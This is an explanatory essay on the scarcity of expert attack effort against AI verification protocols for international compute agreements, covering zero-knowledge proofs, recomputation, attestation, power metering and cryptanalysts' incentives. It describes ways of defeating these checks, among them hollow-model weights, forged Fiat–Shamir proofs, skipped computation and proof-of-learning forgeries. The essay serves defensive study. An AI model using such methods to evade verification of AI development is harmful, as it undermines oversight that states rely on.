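# Scarcity of expert cryptanalytic attention for AI verification protocols

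## What AI verification protocols are and why outsiders must attack them

An AI verification protocol is a procedure by which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, of a claim about the training or running of an AI model, without full disclosure. The prover may cheat, and the protocol is supposed to let the verifier detect it.

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing. Each has to show the other that its data centres comply, but neither will hand over its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because the other side wants them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, and notes that under some agreements every state must both prove its own compliance and check its rival's. *Mechanisms to Verify International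 Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers the problem for the United States and China specifically, and assumes that well-resourced governments will try to defeat the checks. This is a demanding standard, because a protocol that stops a cloud company from cheating to save money may not stop an intelligence agency.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks, confirming that a state's declared computing was what the state says it was and confirming that the state did no undeclared computing. The scheme that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting links the two tasks through record-keeping. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the prover then argues that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

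### Four families of protocol

A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that a calculation came out as claimed while revealing nothing else about its secret inputs. Usually the prover first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without showing them, and then attaches to each answer a proof that weights matching the commitment produced it from the prompt. Cost has been the obstacle to using these proofs. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving inference (running a finished model). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving cost about 72 times as much per GPU as ordinary serving for a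 model with 400 billion parameters, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

Training is harder to prove because a run has so many steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a certificate of the outcome of training that contains only a single pass through the model, so the computation it requires does not grow with the number of steps. This would not help the two states much, because they agreed to limit the amount of computing used in a run, and one pass through the finished model does not measure that amount.

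In recomputation, the verifier reruns part of the work and compares results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an early version, proof-of-learning, in which the prover saves snapshots of the weights during training and records which data went in, and the verifier reruns parts of the training between snapshots. This requires a computer that both sides trust with the weights, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve. Results can also vary slightly between runs because adding the same numbers in a different order on a GPU can give a different total. Unless the prover accepts the overhead of making its runs exactly repeatable, the verifier has to accept near matches, and a dishonest prover can try to hide its cheating within that tolerance.

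Secure hardware offers a third route, attestation, in which a chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement about the code it has loaded. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted on these techniques, lists the limits: the verifier must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and current chips give little protection against an attacker who can physically take them apart. A state that owns the building where the chips are kept has the access and time to do that.

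Sensors outside the chips avoid this trust problem but are less precise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested a power meter on NVIDIA A100 chips. The energy that one arithmetic operation takes depends on the number format and the data, and their measurements ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. An operator can therefore run its declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. Even with the declared format confirmed, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in that format, since the hidden work may use a faster format. That is a worst-case bound, but a schedule that the researchers designed to evade detection still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When the verifier could also re-execute the declared work, under the tightest restrictions they considered,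 the bound fell to 0.059.

AI verification protocols are only partly cryptographic. A zero-knowledge proof is almost entirely cryptographic, so forging one requires defeating its mathematics or its software. Attestation combines a cryptographic signature with a physical barrier around the key. Recomputing samples relies on statistics, and metering power relies on physics. Serious proposals combine these methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every cable into a data centre and hashing all the traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the data behind randomly chosen hashes.

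In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a protocol with still more parts. The trainer publishes hashes of its plan, data and starting weights, taps record hashes of the traffic between machines, and an auditor challenges steps during the run. The trainer answers using a zkVM, a system that proves a program ran correctly so the verifier doesn't have to rerun it. They estimate that this would add single-digit percentages to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. They also list thirteen unsolved problems.

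### How small a chance of cheating

A protocol is sound if the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small stated probability, called the soundness error. Suppose a prover forges 1 percent of the steps in a long training run and commits to all the steps. The verifier then picks k steps at random and recomputes each one. Each check has a 0.99 chance of landing on a genuine step, so the verifier misses the forgery with probability 0.99^k. That probability is 0.37 for k = 100, which is far too high, and 0.0066, or about one in 150, for k = 500.

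The chance of catching a forgery barely depends on the length of the run, which is why sampling appeals to people who want to check whole data centres. It does depend on the fraction of steps forged. A prover who forges only 0.1 percent of the steps gets past 500 checks three times in five, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that catching misreporting at that level with 96 percent confidence takes 3,200 challenges.

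All this assumes that the prover gets only one try. Many systems use the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which replaces the verifier's random questions with a hash of everything the prover has committed to so far. The proof then needs no live verifier, and anyone can check it later. But the prover can retry in private by changing an irrelevant detail of the commitment and hashing again to get a fresh selection of 500 steps. With a 0.0066 chance of success each time, the prover will succeed at least once in a thousand attempts with probability above 99.8 percent.

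Designers respond by making the error for one attempt extremely small. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a spot-checking scheme for commercial AI services, allows for 2^64 attempts and aims to keep a cheater's total chance of success below 2^-40. If at least half the computation is bad, each of the scheme's three pools of samples needs 105 checks, because 2^64 × 2^-105 = 2^-41. If only a tenth is bad, each pool needs 691 checks. By the same arithmetic, catching a cheater who corrupts a hundredth would take around 7,200 checks per pool, and the work of proving grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples.

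### Unbroken and unexamined

Even a protocol that its designers can prove sound needs attackers, because the proof assumes that the protocol's primitives are secure. Primitives are the basic cryptographic building blocks, such as hash functions, ciphers and signature schemes, and nobody has proved that the standard ones are secure. People trust AES, the standard cipher, because capable attackers have tried publicly for a quarter of a century to break it and have found no practical attack.

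Proofs about larger protocols also often rely on an idealisation. The usual soundness proof for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is. The blog post *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls such ideal models "bogus" and warns that they can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice.

Much of the confidence in a protocol therefore has to come from people trying and failing to break it, and how much their failure counts depends on how hard they tried. Suppose a new protocol has a 30 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and reviewers work hard enough that they would find such a flaw nine times in ten. If they find nothing, the chance that the flaw is there drops to about 4 percent. If the review would have caught the flaw only one time in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 28 percent.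 If nobody looks, it stays at 30 percent however many years go by. (With p for the initial chance of a flaw and d for the chance that reviewers would find it, the result is p(1−d)/(1−pd).) These inputs are invented, but with any others it would still be true that an unbroken protocol earns little added confidence if hardly anyone has examined it.

The reviewers should be outsiders because designers who attack their own work tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. Rival states also need outsiders because neither will trust the other's engineers. AI verification is still a small field, and its protocols have faced few attacks by outsiders so far. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they list red teaming, meaning deliberate attack by friendly experts, as missing.

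### Flaws in the design, the code and the claim

A design flaw lets a false claim through even if the software works as its programmers intended. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that lose their soundness once a real hash function supplies the Fiat–Shamir questions, but all of them had been contrived to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a scheme that nobody had built as a counterexample. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, calls the result exciting in theory but judges the circumstances still highly contrived and expects no practical break to follow. That is less reassuring for a treaty than for a payment system, because a state that writes its own training program has some freedom to contrive the circumstances.

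A protocol with a sound design can still be implemented insecurely. In Fiat–Shamir, the hash that generates the questions must cover the statement being proved. If a programmer leaves the statement out, the prover can change it without changing the questions. The security firm Trail of Bits found insecure implementations of Fiat–Shamir in several zero-knowledge proof systems and named the problem Frozen Heart. According to its account, republished by malware.news, malicious users could forge proofs of random statements.

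Machine-checked proofs help, up to a point. FlashProve's designers proved their protocol sound in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that provably accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. The fast verifier for daily use is written in ordinary C++. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence but does not prove that they always agree. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing system, makes the same distinction between FlashProve's proved protocol and its tested programs. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic will not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to read the Lean statements by hand.

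None of that helps if the protocol proves the wrong claim. In the standard arrangement, the architecture is public and the provider commits to private weights. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) showed in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that nothing stops the provider from choosing weights that make a large model equivalent to a small one. The provider declares a large model but sets its weights so that some layers pass their input through unchanged and wide layers carry a signal in only a small part of their width. It then runs the equivalent small model, gets the same answers, and produces valid proofs for the large one.

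The three authors stress that this is not a flaw in soundness, because the equations in the proof do hold for the committed weights. Buyers had misread the proof as evidence of how much computing took place. The same mistake would be serious in compute accounting, because a state could declare hours of work on a large model, do a fraction of it, and use the remaining chip time for a secret training run.

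The same kind of gap can be stated openly in a paper's scope and still be easy to miss. *FlashProve-Next* acknowledges that Song's scheme, at its default settings, tolerates a provider who skips just under half the computation on every response. It also places out of scope "exotic" cheats designed to get around the proof system's checks. In one of these, the provider blanks out the model's internal record of the earlier text in every layer above the sixth of 80. Song estimates that this would save 92 percent of the computation on that text, while the checks might count only about 4 percent of the computation as bad. Excluding such cheats is reasonable if the adversary is a company trying to cut its electricity bill, but a government hiding a training run would have a strong reason to develop one.

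Finding these failures takes different kinds of attackers. A cryptanalyst, who looks for attacks on cryptographic designs, may well find the first kind, and a software auditor may well find the missing hash input. Finding the hollow model took people who knew how transformers, the networks behind today's language models, behave when someone chooses their weights in bad faith.

### The price of finding out late

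When thieves break a payment system, the missing money alerts its owners, but a broken verification protocol gives no such warning because the verifier keeps receiving proofs that pass. Gong and colleagues note that nobody can tell a hollow model from a genuine one by comparing the proofs. A state that finds a flaw first can therefore cheat undetected until someone else finds the flaw and makes it public. Repairing the protocol afterwards does not undo the training run. Cankaya and colleagues also point out that nobody can patch sabotage built into a chip during design or manufacture once the chip is in use. They cite a survey of methods for checking chips, which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

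Other evidence can limit the damage if a protocol fails. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, so that a state that defeats one layer still has to get past the others. But they rate the effectiveness of the human layers as unclear. Technical layers that share a hash function or a proof system also share its flaws, even if they appear separate.

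States that want to rely on these protocols therefore need to know whether a technology with few users can attract enough competent attempts to break it, early enough, for "nobody has broken it" to count as evidence of security, or whether its designers can build it so that less of it needs attacking.

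## How cryptanalysts choose their targets

Academic cryptanalysts mostly pick their own targets, and spending half a year attacking one protocol means giving up other work. Whether anyone examines an AI verification protocol therefore depends a good deal on what researchers stand to gain or lose by trying.

### What an attack costs and what it pays

In *Analysing Cryptography in the Wild*, Albrecht and Paterson draw on some two decades of attacking systems such as SSH and Telegram to describe how the work is done. Researchers first decide what the attacker can do and what would count as a break. They read the documentation and the code, which can take months, or longer if they have to reverse-engineer the software. Then they write a simplified model of the cryptographic core and look for attacks on it. If they find one, they often build a working demonstration, because outsiders take that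 more seriously than an argument. Each of Albrecht and Paterson's own analyses took several person-months. AI models are starting to reduce this labour. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* describes attacks that Anthropic's models found with little expert guidance.

A researcher must do most of the work of an attack before knowing whether there is anything to find, and a well-designed target may have no flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a young researcher has six free months and can either write a paper proposing a new protocol, with an 80 percent chance of success, or attack somebody else's protocol, with a 10 percent chance. The attack is the better choice only if a break is worth more than eight ordinary papers. If half of all failed attacks still led to a paper worth half an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to just under six.

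The blog post *Publication Economics and Cryptography Research* (2006) is by someone who wanted to break ciphers. The writer valued one break of a significant cipher above 20 papers on coin-flipping protocols, but thought that tenure decisions favoured the papers, and feared "10+ years in the wilderness". The writer concluded that people without tenure work on building things. Ashur and Mitchell (2023), in *Special Issue on Failed Approaches and Insightful Losses in Cryptology*, likewise blame the pressure to publish for steering researchers towards safe, incremental topics.

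Recognition for a successful attack depends on the target and the venue. Strong attacks on high-profile targets routinely win best-paper awards at security conferences, according to Albrecht and Paterson, but the flagship cryptography conferences rarely accept such work. Their reviewers ask for more novelty, more technical depth or new primitives. An attack on an obscure protocol would probably meet the same objections and win no award at a security conference.

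Work on AI can also fall between two fields. Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, recalls that when he submitted a now-famous paper to a security conference, a reviewer said it was "not a computer security paper". A cryptographer could easily say that the hollow-model attack is not cryptography.

Supervisors also have to consider their students' careers. Canteaut (2026) suggests in *In Defense of Attacks* that cryptanalysis takes a lot of time, may require too much expertise for a PhD, and brings fewer citations and less prestige than work on security proofs.

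### Little market for cryptanalysis

In *On Incentives and Cryptanalysis*, a talk to post-quantum cryptography researchers, Heninger (2024) claimed that there is "little market for cryptanalysis". She said that ordinary criminals don't need it because phishing is easier, and that anyone who does break cryptography is probably either a government or someone pirating copy-protected content. Canteaut (2019), in *Cryptanalysis*, quotes Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, as saying in 2002 that he knew of no major security system that hackers had penetrated by cryptanalysis. A company worried about theft will therefore spend its money on other defenses.

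Heninger's starkest example is factoring, the problem that RSA depends on. In traffic collected at her university, about 90 percent of connections using TLS 1.2, a common version of the web's encryption protocol, used RSA signatures. Yet she estimated that classical (non-quantum) research on factoring and the related discrete logarithm problem received at most the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist she interviewed, estimated investment in quantum computing at around a billion dollars a year.

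That is a ratio of several thousand to one, but it is better evidence of what investors will pay for than of how much effort goes into breaking RSA. The people building quantum computers mostly want to talk about simulating chemistry, and Heninger expects any break of RSA to be a by-product.

In 2013 Emmanuel Thomé, who works on factoring in France, and three colleagues found a dramatically faster algorithm for one class of discrete logarithm problems. He thinks somebody could have found it five to ten years earlier if the area had been less neglected. He also blames the division of labour in the field. People who design protocols assume that some mathematical problem is hard and build on it, which lets them treat the assumption as settled and stop following the mathematics.

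Conditions are better for cryptanalysts who work on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points behind much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Government money followed the post-quantum competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, and two of Heninger's interviewees did lattice cryptanalysis for the companies PQShield and SandboxAQ. Employing cryptanalysts establishes a company's expertise, so there is some demand for them at firms that sell a new kind of cryptography and want customers to trust it.

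Even here, Heninger reported that researchers produce more lattice assumptions than anyone has the capacity to analyse. Standard assumptions get a lot of attention, but advanced schemes, such as those for computing on encrypted data, alter them in ways that can obscure weaknesses. She called these altered assumptions a good project for graduate students, but added that focusing on constructions was probably better for getting a job. An AI verification protocol that needs a new assumption competes with these for the same limited attention.

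Heninger acknowledged that her evidence is thin, calling the interviews "totally unscientific" and her selection biased. She named seven interviewees, most of whom attack public-key cryptography and so have some interest in saying that such work deserves more support. Her case studies cover quantum computing, factoring, isogenies and lattices, but not zero-knowledge proofs or AI verification. The abstract of her later talk, *Cryptanalynomics* (Heninger, 2024), cites her own experience and more "unscientific personal discussions", but gives no count of papers.

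Canteaut puts cryptanalysis at only 15 to 20 percent of cryptography papers. Her slides don't explain how she arrived at that figure, and it is hard to know what share would be enough, since a single good attack can break a scheme that dozens of papers build on. Still, the figure and her explanations for why it is low fit what Heninger's interviewees said.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Heninger repeated a common complaint that partial results are harder to publish in cryptanalysis than in cryptographic construction. A failed attempt to improve factoring usually doesn't lead to a paper.

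Symmetric cryptography, the study of ciphers such as AES and of hash functions, has a partial remedy. AES scrambles its input in repeated rounds, so an attacker who cannot break the full cipher can attack a version with fewer rounds and publish the result. Small advances also count. Carlini (2019), in a slide crediting David Evans, says that cryptographers consider a scheme broken if an attack's chance of success rises from 2^-128 to 2^-127, whereas in machine learning the chance starts at one half and a break means certain success.

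Unpublished failed attacks are a particular problem for a protocol with few attackers. Suppose three teams each spend four months on it, find no flaw and move on without publishing. The public record then looks the same as if nobody had tried. A state deciding whether to rely on the protocol cannot count that year of work as evidence, because it has no way to estimate how likely the teams were to find a flaw. A fourth team may also spend another four months trying the same ideas.

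Cryptographers have held CFail, a conference for unsuccessful research, since 2019. Boaz (2019) posted the first call for papers on a theory blog, in *Submit your failures to CFAIL 2019*. It told people who had failed to break a cryptosystem that the system might be strong. CFail (2021) asked for "currently unsuccessful but insightful attempts", and Ashur and Mitchell describe how the organisers arranged a journal special issue so that contributors would get ordinary academic credit. Heninger wanted more papers at CFail reporting that a serious attack on lattices had not worked.

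For a treaty, a useful report of a failed attack would state who tried, for how many hours, and with which methods. Otherwise, a designer could collect weak attempts and present them as evidence that the protocol is secure.

### What makes a target attractive

Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic competitions*, points out that there are a limited number of experts able and willing to do public security analysis, and a huge number of proposals for them to analyse. Five features help a design get their attention. The scores below are rough judgements, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). They differ between a zero-knowledge proof of inference, such as FlashProve, and a treaty scheme that combines cable taps, random challenges and trusted hardware.

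| Feature | AES | Proof of inference | Combined treaty scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide deployment | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fame | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean problem statement | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cheap experiments | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewarded partial results | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Deployment matters because an attack on a system in use has consequences. Albrecht and Paterson ask how many people depend on a product and whether any of them are especially vulnerable. They studied Telegram's group chats after other research showed that protesters in Hong Kong were coordinating through them. No treaty yet depends on an AI verification protocol, so finding an attack on such a protocol today protects nobody in particular.

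Fame also attracts cryptanalysts, and a design can become famous early. Bernstein notes that cryptanalysts in a competition may concentrate on the fastest submissions because they guess that these are the easiest to break and the most likely to win. AI verification has no obvious front-runner, although Anthropic's name makes FlashProve more visible than most protocols.

A proof of inference gives attackers a clearly stated task, which is to forge a proof that the verifier accepts for a false claim. But a clear task draws attackers towards the part of the problem it covers and away from attacks such as the hollow model, which needed no forgery. Before attacking a combined scheme, a cryptanalyst has to work out which components matter, what each side may inspect and how much cheating would violate the agreement. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen unsolved problems with their own design,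 so an attacker may reasonably decide to wait for a finished version.

Experiments on AES need only a computer and some time. FlashProve's code is public, and an attacker can study its mathematics on a small model, but testing it at the scale Anthropic built it for takes a lot of expensive hardware. Cable taps and chip enclosures are even harder to test because an attacker needs physical equipment, which for some proposals nobody has built.

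The easiest way to make a protocol more attractive to cryptanalysts is to give them partial results to aim for. A designer can publish versions of a proof system with fewer checks or smaller parameters, which would serve as intermediate targets, as reduced-round versions of a cipher do. Some physical methods already allow partial results. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much computing could be hidden from a power meter, so anyone who hides slightly more than the best schedule they found has made measurable progress.

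### Reasons to expect more interest

The first cryptanalysts to study a neglected field have an advantage, because nobody has found the easy results yet. By Bernstein's count, cryptanalysts publicly broke five of the 15 submissions to the AES competition within a year. Albrecht and Paterson also look for products with unusual cryptography or with claims that seem too strong for their components, and AI verification has plenty of both. The hollow-model attack suggests that a small team can find a substantial problem in this field without years of preparation.

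One break can also attract others. The first published attack on MEGA, an encrypted storage service, required the victim to log in 512 times. Within months a second team reduced this to six logins, and a third then reduced it to two. But MEGA already had users, and its defence that none of them had logged in 512 times gave the next team the obvious goal of reducing that number.

The study of isogenies is lively despite being a small field. Isogenies are maps between elliptic curves, and cryptographers hoped to build quantum-resistant encryption from them. Heninger found little division there between people who design schemes and people who break them, plenty of European funding and a lot of enthusiasm. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, the field's best-known scheme, without setting out to do so. They came across the relevant theorems while doing mathematics that interested them.

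SIKE's history is less encouraging about timing. Its underlying design appeared in 2011, and nobody publicly broke it until 2022. The first attack broke the smallest parameters in about ten minutes on a single processor core, and Bernstein reports that a later version broke the largest in 11 seconds. Castryck and Decru told Heninger that their attack followed from techniques known in the 1990s, and that SIKE might have fallen sooner if more mathematicians had looked at cryptography. SIKE had also been examined in a NIST competition, and *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) calls the depth of that scrutiny rare even by cryptographic standards. The field was small, but it was friendly and well funded and had beautiful mathematics, and finding the attack still took eleven years. AI verification has no such competition, though the participants interviewed in *Competing for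 Attention* (2025) credit competitions with drawing researchers to an area.

In symmetric cryptography, too, the people who design schemes work closely with the people who break them. *Symmetric Cryptography* (Beierle, Mennink et al., 2024) reports on the ninth in a series of seminars held since 2007, where participants presented attacks and security proofs side by side. Two of Heninger's interviewees, Martin Albrecht and Paul Kocher, said that protocol analysis is similar, because someone who tries to prove a protocol secure ends up with either a proof or an attack. This is good for AI verification, because much of the work is designing protocols and proving things about them.

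SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, shows the limits of security proofs. In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and a colleague broke it despite a published proof, by exploiting behaviour that the proof's model had left out. Albrecht and Paterson later helped to prove a theorem in a more detailed model, but in 2023 another team found a practical attack that this model did not cover because of a simplification. Proving a protocol secure catches many mistakes, but the people writing the proof can overlook the same problems as the protocol's designers.

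### Attackers on a government payroll

All of this concerns open research. Kocher told Heninger that the balance is very different in the classified world, where attack work gets most of the budget and the glory. This is one person's remark, but the public record supports it. Princeton CITP's *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?* (2015) describes a leaked American budget request for 2013 and puts the National Security Agency's spending at about $10 billion a year, with more than $1 billion for breaking into computer networks. The request gave priority to "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". Only part of that money goes to cryptanalysis, but even a small part would be far larger than Heninger's figure for factoring.

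Governments have also sometimes been ahead of public researchers. The malware Flame, discovered in 2012, had been exploiting a weakness in the hash function MD5 since at least 2010. Bernstein cites an analysis concluding that Flame's makers used a variant of the known attack that no public researcher had seen, and may have developed it before the public version appeared.

An agency skilled in cryptanalysis benefits when academics work on something else. An NSA employee who attended Eurocrypt in 1992 reported seeing no new cryptanalysis of old designs and added, "I really don’t see how things could have been better for our purposes" (quoted by alinush in *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*). Aaronson, in *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?*, grants that the academic progress of the time was of no immediate interest to the agency, but observes that the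 researchers may never have aimed to serve it.

Heninger's argument about the market is less reassuring for AI treaties than for ordinary users. She argues that cryptography is rarely an ordinary user's weakest point, because few attackers apart from governments bother to break it, but in a treaty the likely cheater is a government. A government can also start earlier than academics, who tend to study protocols after deployment. It can assign people to a protocol as soon as it expects to sign an agreement that uses it.

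States may also influence a protocol's design. According to an internal NSA history that Bernstein quotes, the agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key of DES, the cipher that preceded AES, from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. NSA officials had wondered whether a standard could be strong enough to stop most attackers but weak enough for the agency to break. A delegation negotiating the number of random checks in a verification protocol would be similarly tempted to push for a number low enough that its own state could defeat the protocol.

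The rival state also has codebreakers and would presumably have them examine a protocol before relying on it. If they find a flaw, the state can report it, which stops the other side from cheating that way, or keep quiet and retain the option of using it. A government that means to comply has good reason to report the flaw, but an undecided one may not, particularly if its agencies are used to keeping flaws secret for their own use. If the codebreakers find nothing, they are unlikely to publish what they tried. A smaller country without such an agency therefore learns very little from their work and has to depend on public researchers, who choose for themselves which protocols to attack.

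## How much scrutiny AI verification protocols have had

There are few public researchers for a smaller country to depend on. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that "by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people" in the world work on technical AI verification. Most of them presumably design and build systems, so the number who attack other people's protocols is probably much smaller.

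### People and money

The figure of 50 is imprecise. Five recent papers that propose ways to check inference, listed in the table below, have 35 different authors in total. IFP probably counts people who want to verify agreements between companies or states, and leaves out most of those who build inference proofs for cloud customers and blockchains. Otherwise, these 35 authors would make up most of the field. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, over 100 researchers and engineers attended the workshop in May 2026. But many of them probably work on neighbouring subjects, since the organisers held it alongside a large security conference and the talks covered secure hardware, confidential auditing and formal verification.

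Suppose, with invented proportions, that 50 people each work 1,600 hours a year, spend a tenth of that time on attacks and divide their attacks evenly among ten designs. Each design then gets 800 hours of competent attack work a year, or about six months of one person's time. Albrecht and Paterson needed several person-months for each of their analyses, so 800 hours allows roughly one serious analysis per design per year. If people spend only a fiftieth of their time on attacks, it takes five years for each design to get the same 800 hours.

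Baker and colleagues listed the most important technical problems to solve for verification, and reported that as of early 2025 these "mostly receive little to no work". This is partly because they chose problems that had received little work relative to their difficulty. Their explanation is more informative. Security researchers can usually trust someone, such as the chip's manufacturer or the cloud provider. Under a treaty, the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user may all be colluding on their government's orders. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they normally study, so even a large amount of ordinary security research would leave gaps.

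Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", tamper-resistant devices that would monitor AI chips. In 2025, funders announced another $2–10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms, not all of it for verification. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars, and that a single rack-scale AI system costs over $3 million. The 2024 grants would have covered one such system and left about $1 million for staff.

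Philanthropists and think tanks issued more calls in 2026. The AViD organisers offered quick research grants, the funder Coefficient Giving opened an incubator for new organisations, and IFP offered $10,000 for each winning proposal in a call that includes verification. IFP also wants prize competitions. Most of these calls had no published budget, so it is hard to say how much grant money they add. The largest recent sum is $20 million in commercial seed funding for Attestable, an Israeli start-up that three mathematicians founded in 2025, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. That exceeds the grants of 2024 and 2025 combined, even at the top of the announced range. But the investors are paying for a product, and any attack work they fund will probably concentrate on it.

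### Proof-of-learning, 2021 to 2022

One AI verification protocol has already been through several rounds of public attack. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for commercial uses, such as settling who owns a stolen model or checking training that a company has outsourced. A verifier reruns stretches of training between the prover's saved snapshots and accepts a stretch if its own result is within a set tolerance of the prover's. To save computation, it reruns only the stretches with the largest changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged record would contain suspiciously large jumps.

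Their security argument was partly theoretical and partly experimental. They argued that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible training history takes at least as much work as training the model. They also considered several other ways of forging a record and found that none gave a cheat an advantage. This was reasonable evidence against the forgeries they had thought of, but they had no formal proof that covered the rest.

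Outside researchers published the first counter-example in August 2021. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) borrowed a technique for fooling image classifiers with slightly altered pictures. They reported that a cheat could use it to produce a valid record with much less computation than training requires.

A year later, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) agreed that the scheme was insecure but found that the published attacks barely worked. There was one that neither team had managed to run. Another succeeded only if the attacker chose the spacing between snapshots, which is the verifier's decision. On one standard image dataset, making the spacing and the tolerance ten times smaller stopped it. Fang and colleagues then found new attacks that worked across different settings and took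 a fraction of the computation.

The scheme wrongly assumed that the verifier could set a tolerance loose enough to accept the noise in honest GPU training but tight enough to reject a forgery. Nobody understands the noise well enough to set such a threshold. Rerunning only the training steps with the largest changes made the scheme weaker still, because a prover who knew this rule could steer the verifier towards the parts it wanted checked.

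The scheme also relies on the unproved assumption that someone who already has the finished weights cannot produce a valid record with little computation. Fang and colleagues showed that proving this would require solving open problems in learning theory, including whether the final weights of a training run determine the path that led to them. They noted that this gap had not yet led to a practical attack, but concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of the scheme without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

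All seven of the scheme's designers co-wrote the 2022 paper, along with one other person. The most damaging attack on the protocol therefore came from the people who built it, which complicates the case for outside attackers. But they produced it after outsiders had publicly contradicted their security claim, and the outsiders' attack was useful despite being fragile. The episode also shows that a break changes little if nobody finds a replacement. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to detect data and code designed to fool schemes like proof-of-learning.

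### One mistake in six zkVMs

Unlike proof-of-learning, zkVMs protect money, because blockchains use them to confirm transactions. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) puts the value that production zkVMs secure in the billions of dollars. If financial stakes reliably attracted scrutiny, these systems should have no elementary mistakes.

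*Unfaithful Claims*, published by the security firm OtterSec in March 2026, describes the same class of error in Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Some of these are general proof systems rather than zkVMs in the strict sense. All six use the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which generates the verifier's questions by hashing. The verifier then checks equations that contain both these questions and values from the prover. For this to work, each value must go into the hash before the question that tests it is generated, but in all six systems at least one value did not.

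A simplified example shows why the order matters. Suppose the verifier checks that 3x + 5 = 26, where the 3 came from the hash and x is the prover's claim. If x was left out of the hash, the prover can read off the 3, solve for x and submit 7, whether or not that value is true. Including x in the hash prevents this, because changing x also changes the 3. The real equations had more unknowns, but in four of the systems they were linear like this one, and in Ceno they reduced to a quadratic. OtterSec showed that an attacker could use this method to prove impossible statements, such as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

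The mistake closely resembles Frozen Heart, the missing hash input that Trail of Bits found. OtterSec gives several reasons why the mistake recurs. Academic papers usually describe an interactive exchange between prover and verifier and leave the programmer to work out what to hash. Different teams write different layers of a system, and each assumes that another layer hashes the necessary values. Hashing takes time, so programmers are under pressure to leave out values that seem harmless. Ordinary tests miss the mistake because they run an honest prover. Each repair took a line or two of code.

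Four of the teams fixed their systems within a week of hearing from OtterSec. Expander's fix came in January 2026 and Ceno's in March, both after reports in November 2025. OtterSec gives the dates of report and repair but not how long the errors had existed. The fixes are in public code repositories, so someone could work that out from the history. Until then, these cases don't show how long a flaw of this kind survives in a well-funded system. The only bounty in OtterSec's account is a claimed award of 500k for Expander, which was still pending.

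Later searches found more flaws. *Revealing Semantic Gaps* describes a tool that tests zkVMs automatically. It found 14 previously unknown flaws, all of which the maintainers confirmed and patched. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a tool that acts as a dishonest prover to test the software programmers use to write zero-knowledge proofs. It found 13 bugs in four such toolchains, and seven of the bugs could let a false claim through. A July 2026 survey, *ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, found that existing tools focus almost entirely on Circom, one language for writing proofs, and support zkVMs weakly. zkVMs may therefore still contain flaws that are easy to find.

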